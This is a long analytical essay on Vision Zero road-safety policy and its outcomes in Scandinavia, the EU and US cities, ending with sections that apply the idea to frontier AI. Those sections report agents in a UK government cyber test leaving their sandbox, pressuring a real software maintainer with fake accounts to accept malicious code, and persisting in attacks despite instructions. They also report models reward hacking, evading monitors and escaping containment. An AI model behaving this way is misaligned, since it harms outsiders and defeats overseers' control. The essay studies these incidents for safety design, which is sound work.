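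Norway apparently managed for almost a decade without interim targets for its aspirational goal. Its politicians refused to set a numerical target when they adopted Vision Zero, and the first one appeared in the plan for 2010 to 2013. Deaths had already fallen considerably by then, though a dated target may still help.

This evidence suggests that Vision Zero probably saved lives in both countries, but how many is very uncertain. For Sweden, the 2+1 roads indicate the scale. If the country had converted all its 13-metre roads with the same success, and would have converted none without Vision Zero, the policy would have saved around 75 lives a year through this measure. That is a little over a fifth of the fall in annual deaths since 1997. Both assumptions overstate the policy's effect, but it also led to other measures.

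### A bad summer and a record year

The summer of 2026 was one of Norway's worst for road deaths in ten years, according to *En av de verste ulykkessomrene på ti år* (2026) from Statens vegvesen, the public roads administration. When the agency announced this in September, 91 people had died so far that year, 57 of them between May and August. In all of 2025, 106 people died.

If those 106 deaths had been spread evenly over the year, about 36 would have fallen in the same four months, and chance would very rarely turn 36 into 57. But summer brings holiday traffic and most of the year's motorcycling, so the 57 deaths should be compared with those in other summers. Even if Norwegian roads stayed equally dangerous for ten years, one summer would still be the worst, and it is even less remarkable for a summer to be among the worst.

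In a country with so few road deaths, the yearly count varies a good deal by chance. If the underlying risk stayed at 106 deaths a year, the count would still fall between about 86 and 126 in 19 years out of 20. A single year's count within that range is therefore very weak evidence of whether a policy is working, though a count outside it would be a reason to look for a cause.

A good year can also be due to chance. Sweden's record low of 203 deaths in 2025 was only one fewer than in 2020, and two years with exactly the same risk would differ by ten or more deaths over half the time. But the drop from 324 deaths in 2018 to 221 in 2019 was far too large to be chance alone. No road programme works that quickly, so something else must have changed, perhaps the weather or how people travelled.

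Head-on crashes have been the largest problem in Norway, with 38 so far in 2026, and engineers know how to prevent most of them. Another 21 of the dead were motorcyclists, ten of them aged 16 to 24. The agency has responded with signs at especially dangerous bends and road markings that show riders where to position themselves.

Norway's results over several years are a better reason for concern. Its road deaths fell from 108 in 2019 to 80 in 2021, when the pandemic still restricted travel. According to the European Commission's *Country Profile Norway* (2024), no EU country had a lower death rate that year. But in 2025 Norway had 106 road deaths, nearly as many as in 2019.

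Norway aims to have at most 50 road deaths in 2030, according to Statens vegvesen's *Traffic safety*. Reaching that from 106 in 2025 would take a fall of about 14% a year, more than twice as fast as in Norway's best two decades. Elvik (2023), in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, estimates that following Safe System principles perfectly, from speed limits and road maintenance to drivers' compliance, would cut Norwegian deaths by 50% to 70%. That would have left 32 to 53 deaths in 2025. To meet its goal, Norway would therefore need to follow these principles almost perfectly within five years.

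Unlike Sweden, Norway has also set a year, 2050, for reaching zero road deaths. Elvik calls the estimate conservative, but if it is roughly right, the known methods won't be enough even if everyone applies them fully.

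## Adoption by other countries and by cities

Norway adopted Sweden's goal of zero road deaths but not its principle that the designers of the road system are ultimately responsible for safety, even when victims knowingly broke the law. Norwegian policy rests on ethics, science and responsibility shared by road users, authorities and others. Nævestad and colleagues find no clear duty in the policy to protect people from the consequences of anything beyond their unintentional mistakes.

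Suppose someone deliberately drives at 120 km/h on a Norwegian road with a limit of 80, hits a rock face and dies. A Swedish official is supposed to ask what could have prevented the death, while a Norwegian official can attribute it to the driver. Nævestad and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the difference. Norway has many county roads with little traffic, and it may be unrealistic to rebuild them all so that people who speed on purpose can't get hurt. But Norway still counts the driver's death, so its goal includes deaths that the designers of its road system have no clear duty to prevent.

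The OECD, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the United Nations have mostly promoted the approach under the name Safe System. They treat Vision Zero as the goal and Safe System as the method, which covers management, roads, vehicles, speeds, road users and emergency care. Governments adapt both to local conditions, and Nævestad and colleagues think there may be as many versions as places that have adopted one. Among the stricter accounts, *Polish Experience of Implementing Vision Zero* describes an approach that puts safety above mobility, the economy and the environment. Two places with the same slogan may therefore have little else in common, which makes it hard to say whether "Vision Zero" works.

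### Europe's two deadlines

In 2018 the European Union set a target of halving road deaths and serious injuries by 2030, and a goal of zero or nearly zero deaths by 2050. Crashes killed 19,350 people in the EU in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026). That was 3% fewer than in 2024 and 15% fewer than in 2019, the base year for the 2030 target. To be on course, the EU needed deaths to fall 31% by 2025, and it now needs them to fall about 10% a year to meet the target, according to ETSC's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026).

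The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*, which used preliminary figures, listed only Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Poland and Romania as on track. Bulgaria and Romania still had the highest death rates in the EU in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026) reports 71 deaths per million inhabitants in Bulgaria and 68 in Romania, compared with 19 in Sweden, which had the lowest rate. A country with dangerous roads can often make large gains with measures that Sweden took long ago.

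All 27 EU countries share the same two targets, so the targets can't explain why their results differ so much. Poland has cut road deaths by 43% since 2019. In the Netherlands, where researchers developed Sustainable Safety before Sweden had Vision Zero, the death rate is higher than it was ten years ago. ETSC points out that the Dutch cycle a lot and need more protection than they get.

The target for 2030 is at least possible with known methods. If every EU country had matched Sweden's death rate in 2025, about 8,500 people would have died, well below the target of about 11,400. The goal for 2050 is much harder. Even if the EU halved its deaths by 2030 and again in each of the next two decades, about 2,800 people would die on its roads in 2050.

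### American cities set a date

Washington State published a plan in 2000 to reach zero road deaths and serious injuries by 2030. Chicago became the first large American city to promise an end to road deaths, in 2012, although it didn't use the name Vision Zero until 2017. New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin followed in 2014. In January 2015 the federal transport department made zero deaths its official target. About a dozen cities a year made the pledge from then until 2019.

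Unlike Sweden, most American cities set a date for reaching zero, usually 5 to 15 years away.

| Year set for zero deaths | Cities |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Fremont |
| 2024 | New York, San Francisco, Washington |
| 2025 | Los Angeles, Austin, Portland |
| 2030 | Boston, Denver, Philadelphia, Richmond, Seattle |

None of these cities was close to zero road deaths when the first deadline passed. Between 2018 and 2022, Fremont averaged about 11 deaths a year and Los Angeles about 310.

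A target date for reaching zero deaths can push officials to act quickly, but missing it is a public failure. The coordinator of a city programme with a 2040 target recognised both effects, and worried that any deaths in that year could "undercut the credibility of the process".

Evenson, LaJeunesse and colleagues interviewed the coordinator and eleven others for *Mixed-methods approach to describing Vision Zero initiatives in United States’ municipalities*. They also searched the websites of all 788 American municipalities with at least 50,000 people, mostly in 2020, and found Vision Zero initiatives in 86. Larger municipalities were much more likely to have one. UNC's *U.S. Vision Zero implementation* (2024), a brief on the same research, adds that 16 of 408 regional planning organisations also had one.

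| Found on the websites | Initiatives, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| A target year for zero | 51 |
| An established coalition | 46 |
| A published plan | 39 |
| Regular progress updates or evaluations | 26 |
| Staff, money or other resources shared between partners | 25 |
| A system for tracking whether planned actions happen | 4 |

More of the initiatives had a deadline than a plan for meeting it. Another 21 had paused, ended or shown no activity for a year by 2020, and seven of those were active again by 2022. These numbers are based on websites, which are an imperfect guide to what cities do, so the real numbers are probably somewhat better. But one coordinator reported that most colleagues in public works regarded Vision Zero as just another project.

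The websites mentioned the police more often than any other partner, in 56% of the initiatives. They mentioned engineers in 33% and "transportation" in 49%, which probably included some engineers. This emphasis on the police is odd for a policy that began as an argument for redesigning roads.

American cities also have less power than the Swedish state. They don't write vehicle safety standards, and state governments own many of their deadliest streets. Texas doesn't let Houston or Dallas lower their own speed limits, according to a campaigner in WHYY's *Vision Zero marks a milestone*, and it keeps adding lanes to major roads. A mayor's ability to keep a promise of zero deaths therefore depends heavily on other people's decisions.

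### Deaths in the cities that pledged

*U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (Ferenchak, 2023) used federal records from 2007 to 2019 to compare fatal crashes before and after the pledge in 18 cities that made it between 2012 and 2016. Fatal crashes fell in three cities, but the fall was statistically significant only in New York and Chicago. They rose in the other 15, significantly in five. Fatal pedestrian crashes rose significantly in ten cities and fell significantly only in New York. Allowing for population growth made little difference.

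Some cities had only three years of data after their pledge, which makes a significant fall hard to detect but can't explain why so many cities had increases. The larger problem is that the study doesn't compare these cities with others. American road deaths rose during the 2010s, especially among pedestrians, so a city with a small increase may still have done better than it would have without the pledge.

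Federal records for the country's 100 largest cities, which include 17 of the 18, make a comparison possible.

| Road deaths per 100,000 inhabitants a year | 2008–2012 | 2018–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 cities that pledged by 2016 | 5.07 | 5.85 | +15% |
| The other 83 large cities | 8.35 | 11.71 | +40% |
| Rest of the country | 12.03 | 12.59 | +5% |

If the rate in the 17 cities had also risen by 40%, about 340 more people would have died in them each year. There are several reasons to doubt that the pledges caused this difference.

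New York has a third of the people in the 17 cities and did far better than most of the others. The rate in the remaining 16 rose by 26%, still less than 40%. The early adopters also tended to be denser or richer, and dense cities have slower traffic and more people who travel by train or on foot. After allowing for density, income and the number of people who drive to work, the rate rose by 2.0 deaths per 100,000 in the early adopters and 3.2 in the other cities. If the pledges made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

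Some of the other 83 cities, such as Orlando and Milwaukee, adopted Vision Zero later, which could hide part of any effect. The data are therefore consistent with either a useful benefit from pledging early or no benefit.

Results for single cities can depend on the years chosen. Chicago is one of Ferenchak's two successes, but its death rate rose over the last four years of that study. In 2018–2022 the rate was 21% higher than in 2008–2012. Only New York, Boston and San Francisco had lower rates in the later period, and San Francisco's was just 3% lower.

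The Washington Post also investigated the American programmes in 2025. In *Traffic Deaths Are Preventable*, pmarquez writes that the investigation's results indicate the approach has failed in one city after another. This is plainly right about the cities' own deadlines, but a programme that missed its deadline for reaching zero deaths may still have saved lives.

### New York's record

New York averaged 227 road deaths a year between 2018 and 2022, compared with 275 a decade earlier, while its population grew. Deaths had already been falling by 3.8% a year, from 701 in 1990 to 286 in 2013. At that rate, the city would have had about 218 deaths in 2020, the middle year of the later period. So New York's progress did not speed up after it adopted Vision Zero, but the city roughly kept to its old trend while deaths in most other large cities were rising, which counts in its favour.

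Several studies of New York have comparison groups. Sehtman-Shachar, Billig and colleagues (2024) compared upgraded main streets with similar streets that the city hadn't upgraded, and estimated an immediate fall of about 6% in pedestrian crashes. Mammen, Shim and Weber (2020) linked lower speed limits to fewer traffic injuries. Dragan and Glied (2024) used records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to compare New York with surrounding counties. Injuries fell in the city relative to the counties, especially among Black residents, although the pattern reversed during the pandemic.

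These studies are better evidence than the city's total, and they suggest that the programme prevented injuries. The effect on pedestrian crashes is modest, but lower speeds can also make the remaining crashes less deadly. Deaths fell between 2014 and 2018, although police records, which include minor injuries, show an 18% rise in injuries.

The benefits also seem to have gone mainly to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths fell by 45% between 2013 and 2023, while total deaths fell by only 12%, according to Streetsblog's *Where Cities are Investing, Vision Zero is Working* (2025). Pedestrians had made up about half of those killed, so deaths among everyone else must have risen.

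### Streets that nobody rebuilt

Leah Shahum wrote the Streetsblog article to defend these programmes. She runs the Vision Zero Network, which supports them. She argues that too many places make a pledge and publish a plan without changing their streets much, and that the streets they do rebuild become safer.

| Place | What changed | Reported fall in fatal and serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Traffic calming | 86% |
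| Austin | Protected intersections | 42% |
| Philadelphia | Major safety changes at selected sites | 34% |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 127 projects on dangerous roads | 28% |
| Austin | Lower speed limits on main roads | 15% |

Regression to the mean probably inflates most of these figures. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, each with an average of one serious crash a year. By chance alone, about 80 of them will have three or more in a given year, averaging 3.3 crashes each. If the city changes those 80 junctions in a way that has no effect on safety, they will still fall to an average of about one crash each the next year, and the city can report a 70% reduction.

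Philadelphia's figure is more convincing than most because it is measured against the trend on other dangerous streets. By contrast, Shahum's figure for Orlando, a citywide fall of nearly 40% in deaths, starts from 2020. Orlando's death rate for 2018–2022 was 10% higher than ten years earlier.

Still, earlier evidence on roundabouts, barriers and lower speeds makes it likely that many of these projects worked. They could work well without visibly changing the city's total deaths. Suppose a city with 60 deaths a year rebuilds the streets where three of them occur, and prevents a third of those deaths. It saves one life a year, but its total will often go up or down by eight or more by chance.

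Shahum's explanation is therefore plausible, but like Neucom's defence of zero targets at Laing O'Rourke, it could excuse any number of deaths.

Researchers could test Shahum's explanation by measuring the rebuilding before looking at the deaths. For each city, they could record what share of its most dangerous streets it rebuilt each year, and how thoroughly. Deaths should fall more in cities that rebuilt more, after allowing for density, income and how much people drive. Ferenchak came closest to this by counting words in the cities' plans. Cities that wrote more about cyclists or technology had better results for some groups, but a plan doesn't show how much a city rebuilt. The study also found six "significant" results by comparing twelve terms with three death rates, which should produce about two by chance.

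A city could run a better test. It can't rebuild every dangerous street at once, so it could list those that qualify, rebuild them in random order, and compare the streets it rebuilds first with those still waiting. This would remove the bias that comes from choosing streets after a bad year.

Such a trial would show whether rebuilding works, which few people doubt. It would not show whether a pledge of zero makes a city rebuild more than it otherwise would, and the defence of the American programmes suggests that such pledges often don't. Steve Fulop, as mayor of Jersey City, told WHYY that a city can expect no results from a resolution alone.

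The obstacle is largely political, because safer streets often mean slower driving and fewer parking spaces, and residents object. In interviews in 2025, traffic safety staff in large American cities with high death rates mostly described wide, fast main roads, small teams and little support from elected officials. Staff in cities with low rates were more likely to have money and political backing. Both groups already knew how their cities had done, which may have influenced their explanations. Queens Boulevard in New York, where cars had killed more than 100 pedestrians since 1990, got its bike lane only after a new mayor made road safety a priority.

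### A year without a death

Oslo, with about 680,000 inhabitants, had one road death in 2019, and the person killed was neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist. Helsinki, which is about the same size, had no road deaths in the twelve months to July 2025. American cities with similar populations had far more road deaths between 2018 and 2022. Boston averaged 21 a year, Portland 53 and Memphis 187.

If deaths occur independently and a city expects λ of them in a year, the chance of a year with none is e^−λ.

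| Deaths expected per year | Chance of none in a given year | Chance of at least one such year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 14% | 77% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 14 | About one in a million | About one in 100,000 |

Åland, a Finnish island region of about 30,000 people, recorded no road deaths in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road safety gaps exposed as highest fatality rates triple bloc's average* (2026). At the EU's average rate, it would have about 1.35 deaths a year and none in roughly a quarter of years, so one year without deaths is little evidence that its roads are unusually safe.

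Luck alone can't explain Oslo's result. At Norway's national death rate in 2019, a city of Oslo's size would have had about 14 deaths on average, and the chance of one or none would have been less than one in 50,000. Some of the difference is because traffic moves more slowly in a dense city than on country roads. Oslo had also removed hundreds of parking spaces from its centre, and more than half of Helsinki's streets have a 30 km/h limit.

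But these cities could have gone a year without a road death even if their streets weren't perfectly safe. Over a decade, a city that expects three deaths a year has a 40% chance of at least one calendar year with none. If it can count any twelve months in a row, as Helsinki did, the chance is about 80%. Helsinki's run is good evidence that its expected deaths have fallen to a handful a year, but only weak evidence that they have reached zero.

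Hoboken, a town of about 60,000 people across the river from Manhattan, has a longer and more impressive run of eight years without a road death. New York's rate for 2018–2022 would imply about 12 deaths in that time, with around a one in 250,000 chance of none. Hoboken is small and dense, though, and it is famous because of its record. If 474 towns each averaged one death a year, there would still be about a 15% chance that at least one of them had none in a given eight years.

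Neighbouring Jersey City had a full year without deaths "on streets that it controls". Across all roads in the city, it averaged almost ten deaths a year between 2018 and 2022. The narrower count is a fair way to judge the city's engineers, but it excludes deaths on state highways. Under the Swedish goal, the state would be accountable for those roads too.

### Tickets and police stops

Alongside engineering, New York stepped up traffic enforcement and made it a crime for a driver to injure or kill a pedestrian by failing to yield. Marco Conner has criticised the city's policing for falling unfairly on Black neighbourhoods, and Do Lee has criticised it for being harsh on restaurant delivery cyclists, many of whom are low-paid immigrants. Until 2020 the throttle-controlled electric bikes that many of these cyclists rode were illegal in New York, and riders could be fined $500.

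Delivery cyclists are a strange priority by Vision Zero's own reasoning. A rider and an electric bike weighing 110 kg together carry about 4 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 30 km/h, while a 1,500 kg car at the city's limit of 40 km/h carries about 93 kilojoules. The cyclist is more likely to be a victim than to kill anyone, and often hurries because of how restaurants and apps organise the work. A designer in the Swedish sense would look at delivery times and bike lanes before ticketing riders.

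This doesn't mean cities should give up enforcement. Traffic safety staff in several American cities with high death rates blame an increase in reckless driving on a collapse in enforcement. Ferenchak found that trends in pedestrian deaths were worse in cities whose plans put more emphasis on enforcement, but those cities may have emphasized it because they already had a problem with dangerous drivers.

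The neighbourhoods that unfair policing would harm most may also benefit most from safer streets. In low-income areas of the 100 largest American cities, the road death rate rose by 48% between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, to 18.1 per 100,000 people. In high-income areas it rose by 10%, to 7.1. Dragan and Glied's finding that injuries fell most among Black New Yorkers is consistent with this. But Conner's objection remains, because a fair programme would have to protect these residents without singling them out for police stops.

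Speed cameras avoid some of the problem because no officer decides whom to pull over. Deaths on Philadelphia's most dangerous road fell by 50% after the city installed them, according to Streetsblog, though some of that drop too may be due to chance. Cameras can still be unfair if a city puts most of them in poor neighbourhoods with wide, fast roads and doesn't redesign the roads. Residents would then pay fines for speeding that the road design encourages, and a flat fine takes a much larger share of a delivery worker's weekly pay than of a lawyer's.

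## Responsibility and error-tolerant design in frontier AI

Nobody seems to have proposed a Vision Zero for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some AI researchers have borrowed ideas about safe design from cars, aircraft and nuclear plants without adopting the name. Several American cities did nearly the reverse, adopting the goal of zero deaths but leaving most of their streets as they were. Anyone who wants to compare Vision Zero with AI safety has to draw on separate writing about each. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, comes closest to making the comparison, remarking that car and road safety offer lessons about how to define safety.

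### Designers, users and bystanders

Sweden's broad definition of a system designer might carry over to AI like this.

| On the road | In frontier AI | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Developer, who trains the model | Training, filters, who gets access |
| Transport company | Deployer, who builds the model into a product | What the model can reach and do |
| Road authority | Cloud provider, who runs the computers | Network access, which customers to serve |
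| Crash-test programme | Evaluator | Test conditions, published results |
| Legislators and police | Regulators | Minimum requirements and penalties |
| Driver | User, who gives the model a task | How they use it |
| Pedestrian | Anyone else the model's actions affect | Very little |

The match with road roles is loose, and one organisation can have two roles. For example, an evaluator uses the developer's model but designs the test. AI agents, which are models that work on a task by themselves over many steps, fit worst because an agent is something like a car and its driver combined, and designers built both.

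### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests whether new models could help with cyberattacks by asking an agent to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In July 2026 it ran one such test 122 times, with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

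UK AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled this. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs, faulty instructions made it appear to the agent that the challenge couldn't be solved without going outside the test. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July.

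The set-up doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed. The models also differed in how often they took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

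If the runs were otherwise comparable, a Mythos 5 that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone out of bounds in about one run instead of nine. Cutting off internet access would have prevented all 19 actions. As with the 95% of crashes that involve human error, the contributions of the model's behavior and its internet access overlap, so it is more useful to ask which one somebody can change soonest. An evaluator can close a network connection in minutes but can't retrain the model.

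### What the three rules would require

If designers have the ultimate responsibility, the developer and the evaluator can't each blame the other for a badly configured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which an outside evaluator left internet access open by mistake and the company's models got into real computer systems. But Anthropic wrote that it had itself been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks evaluators to keep internet access closed by default, check this before every test, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor each run as it happens.

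Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. The criminal is as guilty as the drunk driver on the road without a barrier, but the developer still has to ask why its filters let the requests through, and the deployer has to ask why it didn't notice a customer probing hospital networks all night.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI companies should keep clear responsibility for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. They cite a precedent in nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' own security was inadequate. Their conclusion is broader than the precedent because it isn't limited to companies with inadequate security. If a developer's good safeguards fail against an exceptionally skilled criminal, the developer may not deserve blame for the attack,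 but still has a duty to prevent another.

**Users must follow the rules that designers set.** This is fair only if users can tell when they are in danger of breaking one. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report for describing malfunctions as a source of "unintended harm" without making clear whose intentions matter. A lay user can't be expected to spot a fault in a model. Once developers know that such faults occur, they can foresee the harm, and Dobbe argues that developers and deployers are responsible for preventing it.

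Otherwise the user becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a person walking a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

Designers can also write bad rules. Anthropic now wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". A model that is told the second and then gets online has some reason to treat everything there as part of the simulation.

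**When users break the rules, or someone gets hurt, designers must take further steps.** UK AISI did much of what this requires when it paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. About two months later it was ready to resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its incident report states that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", which is very close to Vision Zero's assumption about drivers. In the hospital case, closing the criminal's account would not be enough, because the next criminal will open a new one.

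None of this amounts to a legal duty. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute wants to contribute expertise, not mandate requirements for developers. This puts the institute in roughly the position of Sweden's old road inspectorate. But Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can already matter in American courts, which judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is usual. In a 1932 case, a court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips a cheap safety check may be negligent even if all its competitors skip it too.

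### Nader's argument, applied to AI

In 1965 the American campaigner Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The industry described road safety as a matter of "engineering, education and enforcement", and it used "engineering" to mean the roads. Nader drew attention to the cars, and especially to the "second collision", in which people hit the inside of the vehicle.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument about AI. AUC ("area under the curve") is a common score for how well a model tells two things apart, such as harmful and harmless requests. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The paper argues that a system that causes harm is unsafe whatever its score, because developers measure the model, but the harm comes from how people, organisations and software work together.

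Dobbe gives two examples of the difference between reliability and safety. Accurate face recognition can help a malicious government single people out, so a reliable model can be dangerous. An unreliable weather forecast needn't endanger a flight, because the crew gets new measurements along the way and has trained for sudden changes. Similarly, a 2+1 road can have as many injury crashes as before but far fewer deaths.

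Both works draw on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped found the field of system safety, which looks for hazards across an entire organisation and its technology. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) had earlier drawn seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. In one of her methods, engineers start from the losses people want to avoid and work back to the system states that could lead to them. They then try to redesign the system so that it can't enter those states, and add controls where redesign isn't possible.

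Kroll and colleagues come closer to Vision Zero than they may have intended. They write that failures and even crashes will happen and must be survivable. They distinguish safety, which aims to eliminate defined losses, from risk management, which keeps losses below a tolerable probability. They also say that nobody ever finishes the work, which in effect makes eliminating losses an aspirational goal, though they don't call it one.

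The history they tell is also a warning to them. Carmakers could blame roads and drivers because safety did depend on the whole system. An AI developer can likewise agree that safety depends on the whole system and leave the work to deployers and users. So anyone who makes this argument also has to list who must do what, as Anthropic does in its requests to evaluators.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that many safety-critical organisations should choose simpler models that engineers can analyse. That advice is sensible for a hospital, but it would not have helped in July, when nobody had given Mythos 5 a critical job. Kierans and colleagues point out that general-purpose models can be dangerous because of what they can do, whatever their intended use.

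Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from AI, partly because they think it distracts from harm that is already happening. Their method doesn't depend on that view, because it works for any loss that engineers can foresee. Since July, an agent that tries to deceive strangers is no longer a hypothetical case.

### Resilience and the maintainer who said no

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put the main defences downstream of the model, where the harm would occur. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a model often lacks the context to detect misuse. A fraudster and an honest marketer, for example, may ask for the same persuasive email. Downstream defences such as email filters protect people whichever model the fraudster used. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, society's ability to withstand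 and recover from harm, over policies that keep powerful models in a few hands.

The July test gives them some support. The maintainer's refusal stopped the malicious code, and a member of the public suspected it was harmful and opened it only in an isolated environment. These defences were outside both the model and the test.

But UK AISI reports that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This is like a pedestrian seeing a car coming and jumping out of the way. The maintainer had not agreed to the test and gained nothing from it, and so is the kind of person Vision Zero's designers should protect without relying on their alertness. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would fit Vision Zero better if AI companies helped pay for downstream defences, such as automatic checks on code submitted to public projects.

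Nor does anyone have to choose between resilience and containment, any more than Sweden has to choose between barriers and breath tests.

### No equivalent of 30 km/h

Road engineers can design for the force a human body can tolerate, which is about the same today as it was in 1997. AI developers have no similar limit to design for. A model might help someone steal data, shut down a hospital or develop a pathogen, and these harms have no common unit of measurement and no agreed level that people can survive.

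In frontier AI, access may be the closest equivalent to speed on the roads. An agent without internet access can't message a maintainer, whether or not it believes the maintainer is real. Evaluators can set this limit precisely, but real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. This trade-off between safety and usefulness is much like the one between road safety and travel time.

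The safe amount of access also shrinks as models become more capable, because they can do more damage with the same access. Safe driving speeds have moved the other way, since better cars let people survive faster crashes. An old limit on a model's access therefore becomes less cautious over time. UK AISI had considered open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough.

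### People who mean to do harm

Hardly any drivers want to hit someone, even those who speed on purpose, and Sweden's count of road deaths excludes suicides. An AI goal that similarly excluded deliberate harm would not cover terrorists and other criminals, who account for much of the catastrophic risk that worries governments.

People who want to cause harm also look for gaps in safeguards, whereas a sleepy driver hits the barrier wherever the car happens to drift. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries once has a 1% chance of success, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

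Designing for error still helps against attackers. If the deployer closes an account after three blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success with that account falls to about 3%, even if the filter doesn't improve. The attacker can open more accounts, so the deployer also needs to know who its customers are. But attackers can adapt to each safeguard, a problem road authorities don't face with roadside hazards such as trees.

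### A driver that argues with the barrier

The comparison with roads is weakest where the agent itself may act against its safeguards. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst July case in a simulation with no internet access. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their work so far. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code, edited its summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let it continue.

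Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually answered that this would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. The instruction helped, but at that rate the chance of at least one attack in ten such situations would be about 72%. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

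AI developers have one advantage over road authorities, because they train the driver, which here is the AI model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the same model before this training, and several public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. When Anthropic reviewed its real training tasks in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including opportunities to cheat. Developers are therefore responsible for a model's conduct in a way that carmakers aren't responsible for a customer's drunk driving.

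Since training is imperfect, designers add other layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether such layers fail independently or share weaknesses. If three layers each independently fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If the same conditions defeat all of them, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third layers add no protection.

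A steel cable barrier on a road works just as well when the driver is drunk. But if an AI agent persuades itself that its target is simulated, the same argument may get it past both its training and a monitor that reads its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in the company's own incidents for this reason. This favours barriers that work whatever the agent believes, such as a closed network. Even these can fail if the agent is capable enough. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has disclosed that models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

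## Whether a zero goal can govern catastrophic AI risk

Even a sealed network can fail, so nobody can promise that frontier AI will never cause a catastrophe. Road designers can't promise an end to road deaths either, but Sweden still aims for zero. If developers and governments adopted a similar goal for AI, they would treat any remaining chance of mass deaths as a problem they still had to solve, while they kept building and using AI systems. Whether people could tolerate that remaining risk, as they do on the roads, depends on how well developers can learn from failures and whether anyone could recover from the worst ones.

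### The case for zero

Anyone who rejects a goal of zero has to name a risk they would accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of treating a system as too dangerous if its yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in 10 million or more. That limit seems strict if every such event kills exactly 1,000 people, because a system at the limit would then kill one person every 10,000 years on average. But the same limit would apply to an event that killed all eight billion people on Earth, which at that probability would average 800 deaths a year. A government could set stricter limits for larger events, but it would still have to tell the public how many deaths it had decided to allow.

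Zero is also a fixed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI companies judge a new model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds compared with, for example, their previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a company accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than its last one. After 25 models the risk could be almost eleven times as high, although no single increase looked alarming. European transport regulators use a safer comparison, requiring a new system to add no more risk than the best existing ones. That keeps risk from rising, but only a target below the present level requires anyone to reduce it.

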